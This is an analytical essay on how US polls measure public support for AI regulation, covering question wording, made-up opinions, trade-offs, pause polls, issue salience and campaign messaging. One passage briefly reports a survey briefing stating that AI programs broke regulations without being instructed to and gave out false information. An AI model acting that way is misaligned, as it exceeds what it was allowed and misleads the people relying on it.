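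The AI Policy Institute bought the sample for its June 2026 AI poll through Cint and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which the experiment suggests only partly solves the problem. Its three agree/disagree statements drew the highest support in the survey, with 86% wanting a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% wanting Congress to address the risk of losing control, and 82% opposed to building AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it. Three proposals that respondents could support or oppose got between 59% and 71%. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the proposals also differed, and an off switch is easier to like than "national-security testing". The statement about Congress also combined a claim that the risk is serious with a demand for action, so people could agree because they accepted either half.

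If 12% of the institute's respondents agreed automatically, support among the rest would be about 80%, compared with the reported 82%. If *a* is the share who agree automatically, a majority of the other respondents are in favour when the topline is above (1 + *a*)/2. That threshold is 52.5% at the Bovitz rate of 5% and 56% at the Cint rate of 12%. Even if *a* were as high as the 42-point gap on the FBI question, the threshold would be 71%, still below the institute's figure. Correcting for acquiescence can therefore turn a narrow majority into a minority, but at the usual rates it takes only a few points off support of 80%.

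YouGov's experiment on British help for Ukraine found an effect of similar size. When asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough, 22% of respondents said yes, and 24% agreed when the question read "agree or disagree". Only 17% chose "too little" when the options were too little, too much and about the right amount, though the middle option probably explains some of the difference. The gap between 24% and 17% is modest in absolute terms, but it inflates the smaller figure by about 40%, so the format distorts estimates of unpopular views proportionally more than estimates of popular ones.

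AI polls have long used agree/disagree questions. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* repeated a European Union question, asking Americans whether robots and AI "require careful management", and an overwhelming majority agreed. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*, run for a non-profit that does research for the American government, asked 2,050 adults in November 2022 whether AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection". According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own AI poll the next spring, 82% were in favour. It is hard to object to careful management or adequate protection. Two months after the MITRE survey, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. The format explains some of that drop, but the larger reason is probably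 that Monmouth named an actual institution.

Long lists of proposals have the same weakness. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (Short and Casper, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York, in which 17 of 18 AI policies had majority support. Verasight's 2026 poll found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems and 80% for letting the federal government block a risky one. When nearly every policy gets a majority, a majority is weak evidence of support for any one of them. The order of the policies is more useful, because people who agree with everything raise every item by the same amount. In Short and Casper's survey, support was highest for labels on AI-generated content (91%) and lowest for slowing the overall pace of AI development (38%). At most 38% of those respondents could have been saying yes to everything,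 since anyone who did would have supported slowing AI too.

Large majorities express caution about AI even when a question offers no statement to agree with. In July 2026, YouGov gave Americans three options and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 24% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported almost the same split in October from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, with 64% choosing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". People who tend to agree with any statement have no obvious answer to pick in these questions, so the similar results from two independent pollsters are good evidence that acquiescence did not create the public's caution about AI.

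### Opinions people make up on the spot

In work published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers people gave to the same survey questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If they had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart, but the differences were about the same. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. He called such answers non-attitudes, meaning answers made up on the spot by people who had no opinion before the question. Critics later objected that a vague question can also make people with real opinions change their answers, so Converse may have overestimated how many had none.

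Pollsters can detect non-attitudes by asking about laws that do not exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about an invented "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Nobody appears to have tried this with an invented AI bill, although it would cost little. A pollster could include a plausible but meaningless proposal in a list of real ones and use its support as a baseline for judging the others. If 60% supported "the federal AI coordination standard", a real bill with 70% support would look much less impressive.

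The AI Policy Institute's July 2024 questionnaire on SB 1047, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, asked about eight provisions of the bill separately and offered "not sure" each time. The share choosing "not sure" ranged from 18%, for a provision on cybersecurity, testing and risk management, to 35%, for a public computing platform for AI research. It was 34% for the new state office to oversee developers. Opposition stayed between 5% and 13%, so most of the difference between a provision with 74% support and one with 53% came from how many people felt able to answer. People found it easier to answer when the description included "safety" or "catastrophic harm".

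Later in the questionnaire, 38% of the same respondents were unsure whether their legislators should vote for the bill. The pollster then asked whether the bill was too aggressive in regulating AI, just right or not aggressive enough, and reported no "not sure" figure. The results were 14%, 60% and 25%. These add up to 99%, so nearly everyone who was unsure whether the bill should pass apparently still gave an opinion on its strictness. Many of them probably chose "just right" because it was the safe middle option, but an advocate could still quote the 60% as evidence that Californians endorsed the bill's strictness.

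Other evidence also suggests that opinion is soft. Monmouth found 55% in favour of an FDA-style regulator and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% against, raising net support from +14 to +49. Unformed opinion is only one possible reason for the gap, because OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two polls and the samples differed. Monmouth interviewed 805 adults, while Rethink Priorities used a separate online panel, adjusted to match the population. Rethink Priorities warned that more work was needed to ensure such questions measured real attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions". Smeltz and El Baz's *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, a report on a June 2025 poll for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, described Americans as still forming their views. In that poll, only a plurality preferred more regulation.

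Converse's method would show how soft these opinions are, but it requires interviewing the same people more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did that in 2026, and the total demand for more regulation barely changed. But the total can stay stable while many people change their answers, if roughly as many leave a position as join it. The number of respondents who gave the same answer twice would be a much better measure of how firm their opinions are.

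People without a real opinion do not necessarily inflate support. Suppose a poll with no "not sure" option finds 70% for an AI bill and 30% against, and 30% of respondents have no real opinion. If those people answer at random, they add 15 points to each side. Real support is then 55% and real opposition 15%, so the poll understates the lead among people with opinions. If they all say yes, because the bill sounds sensible or because AI makes them uneasy, real support is 40% and real opposition 30%. Supporters then still outnumber opponents by four to three, but they are no longer a majority of the public.

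The SB 1047 polls suggest that made-up answers lean towards yes, since most of the supporters who dropped their support later in the July questionnaire became unsure, not opposed. In the worst case, where every made-up answer is a yes, the threshold formula for acquiescence applies again, with the share of people without opinions in place of *a*. If a third of respondents have no view, a topline below 67% could mean that only a minority of those with a view support the proposal. This would seriously weaken the evidence of support for proposals polling in the fifties and sixties, but it assumes that the pollster gives respondents no way to say they have no opinion.

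One remedy is to inform respondents before asking their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) first told respondents what AI programs had already done wrong, including breaking regulations without being instructed to and giving out false information, and then presented arguments on both sides. The 79% support it found for mandatory tests is a better guide to what people might think if they spent time on the subject than to what legislators will hear from constituents who have not. A briefing also has to choose which facts to include, and starting with AI's failures probably makes respondents less receptive to the case against regulation.

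### Support without a price

Ordinary polling questions let respondents support every goal without choosing between them. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but respondents rated each goal separately. About as many put a high priority on protecting workers, and majorities put one on limiting environmental harm and on growing the economy. A law usually has to give up some of one goal to get more of another.

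The off-switch question has the same problem. The AI Policy Institute's report acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism and lists several possibilities, including controls on specialised chips, cutting off access to a model and shutting down the power to a data centre. These would affect different companies and have very different costs. A bill would have to specify one, and the 86% who want an off switch have not said which they would accept.

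Some pollsters do mention a trade-off. Gallup's 2025 question is the most quoted, and Vigers and Lall give nearly its full wording in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Respondents chose between the government maintaining safety and data-security rules for AI, even if development slowed, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. The survey found that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose faster development, and 11% were unsure.

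This Gallup question is better than most because both options come with a drawback. But the drawback of choosing safety is slower AI development, which many respondents would see as a benefit, since nearly two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too quickly. The wording also refers to maintaining rules, which sounds less disruptive than writing new ones, and it combines AI safety with data security, which people have cared about for longer. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind. Elsewhere in the same survey, support was much lower for a proposal closer to legislation. While 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, only 54% said the US government should create rules for the companies developing AI, about as many as wanted companies to work out shared rules together (53%).

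Balara's Fox News report includes a question that looks like a trade-off but doesn't mention a downside to protection, such as fewer jobs or more expensive products. Asked which should have priority in AI regulation, 80% of registered voters chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a blunter question from March 2025, in which 62% of voters wanted "strict rules" to make AI safe and fair even if they slowed innovation, and 20% preferred fewer rules. That 62% is 18 points below Gallup's figure for a similar trade-off. The difference is probably due in part to the word "strict" and in part to the alternative answer, which offered competitiveness as well as speed.

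Opponents of regulation most often warn that it would mean losing to China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when Change Research tested this argument on 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules, and more Republicans were for them than against. The argument did have some effect in a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, which asked the same question before and after raising the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI. Support for developing the technology as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits.

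Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has done the most to add drawbacks to survey questions systematically. Its survey of 2,036 people in early 2026 first asked them to rate twenty principles for a good future with AI, then added a drawback to the principles, and finally made people choose between pairs of them. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, support barely changed when the drawback was a burden on companies or slower innovation. Some 87% thought accountability important even if it created liability risks for companies, and 86% said the same of verification even if it slowed innovation.

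Support fell considerably when a policy required the country to give something up. Fathom found 83% in favour of slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, until the risks are better understood. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 47% supported international cooperation, but only 34% did once it required the United States to cede control, a 13-point drop from a near-majority to a clear minority. The result also depends on the question format. When asked to choose between coordinating AGI with other countries and keeping full American control, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Respondents to the Fox News poll were also divided on a plainer question, with 51% for coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% for acting independently.

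In a conjoint experiment, people choose between pairs of packages whose features vary at random, rather than judging a single proposal, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature counts. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of regulatory proposals on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Before each set of pairs, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

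Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it aimed at safety than when it aimed at innovation, the largest effect. Whether governments or firms made the rules, and whether the rules were international or national, each made a difference of about 3 points. The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries. It was strong in the United States, but in China it was too weak to rule out chance. Americans also preferred governments to firms as rule-makers, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

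A gap of 12 points means that respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%. That understates the preference, because in 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. For the pairs that differed, the figures imply that roughly 60% chose the safety proposal, far below the 80% that Gallup and Fox News reported for safety or the public interest. Some of the difference is noise, since 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check and those who passed it had slightly stronger preferences. But some of it is probably real, because people give safety less weight when it is one feature among several, and the rival proposal is also a reasonable regulation, than when a question asks about safety alone.

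The experiment is a limited guide to feasibility. Every package was some form of regulation, so respondents could not choose to do nothing, and no package stated what it would cost. Even the less popular features earned average ratings above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, as in the lists where every proposal wins support. The study is better evidence of what kind of rules people want than of whether they would accept the costs.

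These questions rarely mentioned anything the respondent would personally give up, such as money for a higher subscription or an AI tool they use at work. Fathom came closest, since Axios reports that it tested some principles against higher costs for taxpayers, but the results Fathom highlights concern costs to companies and harm to innovation and American power. Gallup's respondents considered slower progress. Mentioning a direct personal loss could reduce support by more than any of the shifts reported above. Costs to companies barely reduced support, while the threat from China shifted it by around 14 points and a loss of national control by about 13. A drop of 13 or 14 points would leave a comfortable majority where support starts at 80%, but not where it starts near half.

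### The pause polls

Pollsters have asked about pausing or slowing AI in many ways, and the results show all of these effects. The idea entered public debate in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. YouGov tested three wordings that spring and found between 58% and 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities repeated the question in April with 2,444 adults and found 51% support. Its version said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one YouGov version had said more than 1,000, and it mentioned that other leaders disagreed. The mention of disagreement cannot explain much of the gap, because one of YouGov's versions also included an objection and still got 60%. The gap is more likely due to the vaguer description of the signatories or the different panel.

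Other differences between polls arise because some offer a middle answer. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 72% preferred slowing AI development to speeding it up. The AIMS survey, run that year by the research non-profit Sentience Institute, let people say that the pace was fine. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% thought AI was developing too fast, 30% were content with the pace and 19% were uncertain. *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a January 2024 Verasight survey in which respondents read an argument for each side and 29% sided with neither.

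More recent polls have found higher support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had published the open letter and campaigns for such a pause, found that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), from a non-profit that studies how companies can earn public trust, found in August 2026 that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully.

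| Poll | What respondents judged | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2023 | Pause on some AI development, three wordings | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Same pause, more neutral wording | 51% | 25% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down or speed up, one argument each | 47% | 24% |
| Short and Casper, March 2025 | Slowing the overall pace, three states | 38% | – |
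| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause until proven safe | Just under two-thirds | – |
| Fathom, early 2026 | Slowing AGI until risks are understood | 83% | – |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Just Capital, August 2026 | Pausing or slowing to evaluate each release | 72% | – |

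Concern about AI may well have grown, but the rise from 51% in 2023 to 72% in 2026 does not show it, because the questions are too different. Just Capital's 2026 question combined pausing with slowing, which is a milder request, and attached a reason that is hard to argue with. Half of its 72% were only "somewhat" in favour.

The two surveys also found different attitudes among heavy users of AI. In Just Capital's survey, 78% of the most frequent users supported a pause, a higher share than among other respondents. Fathom's heaviest users were the most willing to give up governance for speed. This may be because Fathom made people choose between governance and speed while Just Capital mentioned no trade-off, but the surveys may also have defined heavy use differently.

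The two results from the AI Policy Institute matter most for feasibility because they came from the same respondents on the same days. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, but 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. That 42-point drop is far larger than any plausible correction for acquiescence. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar result from a September 2026 poll, which found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

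Support for mandatory rules held up much better when the institute offered a milder alternative. Required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards beat company-led standards by 62% to 24%. Members of Congress considering a ban would usually have milder bills to choose from too, with reporting rules, testing requirements or voluntary commitments. The 21% is therefore the more realistic guide to public support for a ban, and the figures in the sixties are the more realistic guide to support for mandatory rules.

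## How much voters care: measuring the salience of AI

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Majority support for AI rules puts little pressure on legislators unless some supporters would change their vote over the issue. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 75% favour an AI bill and 15% oppose it. A legislator who blocks the bill would lose 750 votes if one supporter in a hundred switched over it. A legislator who backs it would lose 1,500 votes if one opponent in ten did. The legislator would therefore lose fewer votes by siding with the opponents, even though supporters outnumber them five to one.

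More generally, backing the bill wins votes on balance only if

p × s > q × o

where p and q are the shares for and against, and s and o are the shares of each side who would change their vote over it. A topline supplies p and q. Pollsters who measure salience are trying to get at s and o, but they mostly learn how much the public as a whole says it cares, which is a rough substitute. Someone can name AI as a top concern and still vote by party. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, report that 64% of registered voters interviewed by Pew in July thought of their coming vote for Congress as a vote for or against President Trump.

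### Open questions, lists and ratings

An open question offers no answers to choose from, so respondents name only what comes to mind first. In the same Pew survey, 2,779 registered voters named the one issue they most wanted their local congressional candidates to talk about. The economy came first with 29%, and about half of those answers were about the cost of living. Government ethics (9%) and immigration (7%) followed. The smallest share that Daniller and colleagues list is 4%, and AI fell below it.

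Gallup asks Americans every month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It has no category for AI and puts answers about AI under "advancement of computers/technology". In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, that category drew 1% or less every month from April to September 2026.

The question format partly explains why the public looks so indifferent to AI. A worker who expects AI to take their job may well answer "jobs" or "the cost of living", which Gallup would count as an economic problem.

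Survey questions that list issues remind people that AI exists but limit how many issues they can choose. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) uses the usual format, asking likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of sixteen, then the second biggest. The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters for their top two issues between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 6% included AI. In the same poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% of all respondents thought so but did not put AI in their top two.

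Those three numbers imply that about 2% of voters (27 minus 25) both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% who put AI in their top two came from the 73% who did not expect extinction, or about 5% of that group. Rounding could move either share by a few points, but at most about one in nine of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a leading political issue. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, though, because a top-two question cannot distinguish a voter's third priority from their last.

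Polls that ask about AI alone produce the highest numbers. *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports a poll for the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, in which 81% of voters said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Questions like this let respondents call every issue important. When Gallup (2024) asked registered voters to rate campaign issues one at a time, 90% said the economy would be extremely or very important to their vote, 85% said the same of democracy and 83% of terrorism and national security. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% called the economy "very important" in October. The Rainey Center's 81% is close to these figures, but its question counted "important", a weaker answer than "very important", and included job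 protection, which few people would call unimportant.

Naming AI may also increase the worry that a question is meant to measure. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked 6,594 people about several possible job losses. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job in that time when the question gave no cause. Losing a job for any reason includes losing one because of AI, so the second figure should have been at least as high.

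### How AI can rank 29th and still beat abortion

In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, respondents typically see a few issues at a time and pick the most and the least important. If someone shown issues A, B, C and D picks A as the most important and D as the least, the pollster knows how they rank five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. By combining answers from many random sets, the pollster can rank forty issues without asking anyone to put all forty in order. This method prevents respondents from calling every issue important, and it doesn't require them to think of AI unprompted.

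Blue Rose used MaxDiff to ask which issue facing America was the most important, and AI ranked 29th out of 39. In a second slide deck from March, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), AI ranked 30th out of 40 and was "still below average in importance". In both decks, AI had risen faster than any other issue.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the first ranking. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* said that AI had become a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. *Do Americans really hate AI?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Andy Hall, who cited AI's 29th place in the same ranking as evidence that people outside the technology industry "really don't care about AI yet".

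The text of Blue Rose's original deck gives AI's rank and its rise. Gizmodo adds that AI had passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, which would fill half of the ten places below it. Gizmodo also said AI had passed them "for most voters", but the ranking doesn't show that, because MaxDiff ranks issues by their average across the sample. Blue Rose also asked about importance to the country, which may not be what people vote on.

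An issue's average rank is also a poor guide to votes because it doesn't show how many people put the issue first. Suppose 10% of voters put abortion first and everyone else puts it near the bottom, while nearly all voters put AI in the middle. AI would have the higher average rank, but abortion would decide far more votes. Rank depends on how the pollster divides up the list, too. If prices, wages and taxes are separate items, economic issues can take several places above AI.

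The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, makes a broader complaint in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It calls the first deck a Democratic messaging document because the deck ends by identifying which AI rhetoric increases support for Democrats. ITIF also objects that Blue Rose made people choose between helping workers and enriching technology companies, and that it emphasised the 69% who thought an AI smarter than humans would be harmful over the near-even split between optimists and pessimists about AI in general. These are fair criticisms of the opinion questions, but they apply much less to the ranking, which gave respondents a list of issues and no arguments.

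| Method | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, one problem | Gallup, April to September 2026 | 1% or less |
| Open question, one campaign topic | Daniller and colleagues, July 2026 | Below 4% |
| Two top issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |
| Forced ranking of many issues | Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | 29th of 39 |
| Rating of AI alone | Harbath | 81% |

The figures in the table are compatible if most people care about AI a little or a moderate amount. A voter who considers AI the tenth most important issue would not show up in Gallup's count or The Argument's, would place AI in the upper half of Blue Rose's list, and would probably tell the Rainey Center that a plan for AI was important. The top-two question is probably the most useful for predicting votes, because people also have to prioritize their concerns when they vote. The rating of AI alone is the least useful,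 and it is the kind of number advocates are most likely to quote.

Members of Congress act on what they believe voters care about, which may differ from what polls find. For *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the November 2026 midterms. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 93%, the economy by 74% and health care by 37%. Only 6% named AI or data centers (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). The match with The Argument's 6% is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of voters, not staff. But The Argument's poll also supports leaving AI out of a list of three, so the staff seem to have judged voters about right.

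### The trend since 2024

Pollsters keep changing their questions and lists of issues, which makes it hard to track AI's salience from 2024 onwards. For its *Most important issues facing the US* series, for example, YouGov used to ask people to rate each issue and then choose among those they had rated equally important, but since June 2025 it has shown everyone the whole list at once. Any change in AI's standing that month could be due entirely to the new method.

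Gallup has kept its question the same. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a post on an AI safety forum, reports that Gallup's technology category drew less than 0.5% in 2025. The category drew 1% or less through the spring and summer of 2026. These numbers are so close to zero that salience could have doubled between the readings without the series showing it clearly. Blue Rose's ranking is better at detecting change among issues that few people put first, and AI made the largest gain of any issue in it in the year to early 2026. The two trends are consistent, because an issue can climb past a dozen others in the bottom half of a list while almost nobody names it unprompted.

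Concern about AI can grow without AI becoming a higher priority for voters. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the past year, with little division between the parties. But AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) described the priorities of voters in both parties in October. In the November election, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

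### Soft opinion or latent demand

Analysts agree that AI's salience is low but disagree about what will happen to opinion when salience rises. On one view, people hold their opinions about AI loosely and will adopt their party's position once the parties take sides. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, 22% with the Democrats and 23% with the Republicans. On each of the eleven other policy areas that Daniller and colleagues report, a third or less agreed with neither party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild 2026) found that only slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI in September.

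So the parties have plenty of room to pull their voters in different directions, as Democrats' reaction to Nancy Pelosi's name in the joint SB 1047 poll suggested. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quotes analyst Daponte-Smith, who is watching for a political entrepreneur who might make AI their own issue in one of the parties, as Trump did with trade. If one party embraced AI rules and the other campaigned against them, the rules could keep majority support nationally but lose most of one party's votes in Congress.

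Hall argues that public dislike of AI is soft because Americans have disliked social media for ten years without taking meaningful political action, so their dislike of AI might not lead to any either. But Hall predicts a real populist backlash once unemployment moves by about two percentage points and people see AI as the cause.

That prediction is close to the rival view, which treats current opinion as latent demand, meaning opinion that has little political effect until an event gives people a reason to act on it. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights nationally, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think AI remains an abstract danger to most voters because they don't see it affecting their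 own lives. Their poll offers some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, also treats the large majorities for regulation as demand that a candidate could draw on, and expects AI to become a wedge issue that cuts across the usual party positions.

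The comparison with abortion is useful, but it overstates how easily AI could become a voting issue. By 2022, activists on both sides had spent decades organising around abortion, and voters knew which party to blame. After an AI disaster, the half of the public that agrees with neither party might not know whom to punish. An event can also raise an issue's salience and divide the parties at the same time. The Pew Research Center reported in August 2022 that abortion had become more important as a voting issue, and that Democrats had driven the rise. If AI followed a similar pattern, both sides of this debate would be partly right, because the demand would appear but the bipartisan majority would disappear.

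If voters came to care more about AI, they would not necessarily want the policies that pollsters test now. In The Argument's poll, voters said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that people had not worked through what such policies involve, since a basic income might mean $15,000 a year or $50,000. Voters who have lost work to AI may care little about whether companies publish their safety-test results. Jain thinks anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying. The evidence so far indicates that opinion would probably move further towards restricting AI after a visible harm, but there is much less evidence on whether voters would then reward politicians for a particular bill.

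### Which messages make people care

If AI's low salience is the obstacle, advocates have reason to look for messages that raise it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later paper whose first author works for the foundation, argues that warnings of human extinction fail to engage the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect with a danger nobody has experienced.

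They tested this on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote eighteen messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and so saw each message three or four times on average.

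Messages about jobs did best. Those about children came close behind and varied least, so their success depended little on exact wording. Weapons of mass destruction were in the middle. Existential risk had the lowest average, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six, so the paper's summary is wrong to call it the weakest theme in every demographic group. A theme's score can be fragile when it rests on three messages. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health average.

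The design can show which message people find stronger than the others, but not whether any of them would make people act, because even someone who would never sign a petition has to choose. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not measure how high respondents ranked AI before and after reading the messages. Their focus groups give another reason for caution, because participants cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw the problem as political. The main result still agrees with The Argument's poll, where people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to rank AI as a top issue. Belief in catastrophic risk therefore probably does little by itself to raise the salience of AI.

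Blue Rose measured how much different messages increased support for candidates for governor, which is closer to measuring votes. The best AI message, a promise that people and not machines would make important decisions on health care, jobs and legal rights, added 1.9 points. Messages on protection from AI fraud and deepfakes added 1.7 and those on children's safety 1.3, while one attacking Trump and technology billionaires over data centers added 0.6. These gains are small, and they come from people who had just read the message without an opponent's reply. In its other deck, the firm's example of effective AI populism was a video script claiming that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF replies that no credible research supports that figure. A campaign built on that claim might raise AI's salience, but opponents could easily attack the claim.

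### Whether higher salience would help a bill

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks advocates should often avoid raising AI's salience. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that once some aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, the state of the economy and the national mood will shape policy more than the merits of the proposals. AI's effects spread through complicated systems, so voters will find it hard to tell what AI caused. They may blame AI for a rise in unemployment that has other causes, and not notice gains from faster drug discovery or small productivity improvements.

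Politicians would then attach AI to the arguments they were already making. Leicht's main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of corporate power who now argues for pausing AI. Whether such a proposal succeeds depends largely on how voters feel about Sanders's wider politics. The proposal may also address the original concern poorly. Leicht considers the bill that Sanders wrote with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez ill-advised and almost certain to fail.

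Leicht thinks redistributing money to workers who lose their jobs would need public pressure, because politicians would never agree to it quietly. But frontier safety rules and international treaties depend on getting details right, so Leicht thinks experts and legislators should settle them before the public becomes heavily involved. Higher salience may make Congress more likely to pass some AI law, but make that law less likely to resemble the one in the poll.

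One objection to keeping an issue quiet is that it delays the public's say. Leicht answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution first and let voters judge the result. Advocates may also object that companies will spend heavily to block any rule unless the public is angry. Leicht accepts that stirring up anger is a rational response to an industry that refuses to compromise, and warns companies that the populist rules they get later could be much worse. This argument works only if companies believe the warning, and low salience gives them a reason to doubt it.

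*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* takes a more hopeful view of public hostility. The post agrees that low salience is the bottleneck and wants to raise it, but describes three ways in which dislike of AI can matter without a popular movement for a particular law:

- **Permission.** People with leverage, such as whistleblowers and journalists, are more willing to act when they expect the public to approve. Investigative reporters who attacked the big trusts in the early twentieth century both drew on public resentment and increased it.
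- **Lip-service.** Companies make promises to avoid a backlash, and activists, investors and regulators can later hold them to those promises. Oil companies' climate commitments were often superficial, but the post argues that the realistic alternative was no commitment at all.
- **Friction.** A council member, state attorney general or legislator in a precarious seat can attack AI for easy credit. Companies that expect this may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations, even if each attack fails.

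One commenter on the post objected that crude hostility to AI art had driven people towards the camp that wants AI to advance faster. Someone replied that this camp's main forum had only about 13,000 members. That is weak evidence either way, since the forum's size does not show how many people changed their minds.

The post offers historical examples instead of a test, and some of them fit its argument badly. It credits public opposition with stopping the Keystone XL oil pipeline and Trump's attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act. But those fights involved organised opponents who cared intensely, and polls do not show that intensity about AI. Local resistance to data centers is a better example, because the people affected live nearby and can attend the meeting where officials decide.

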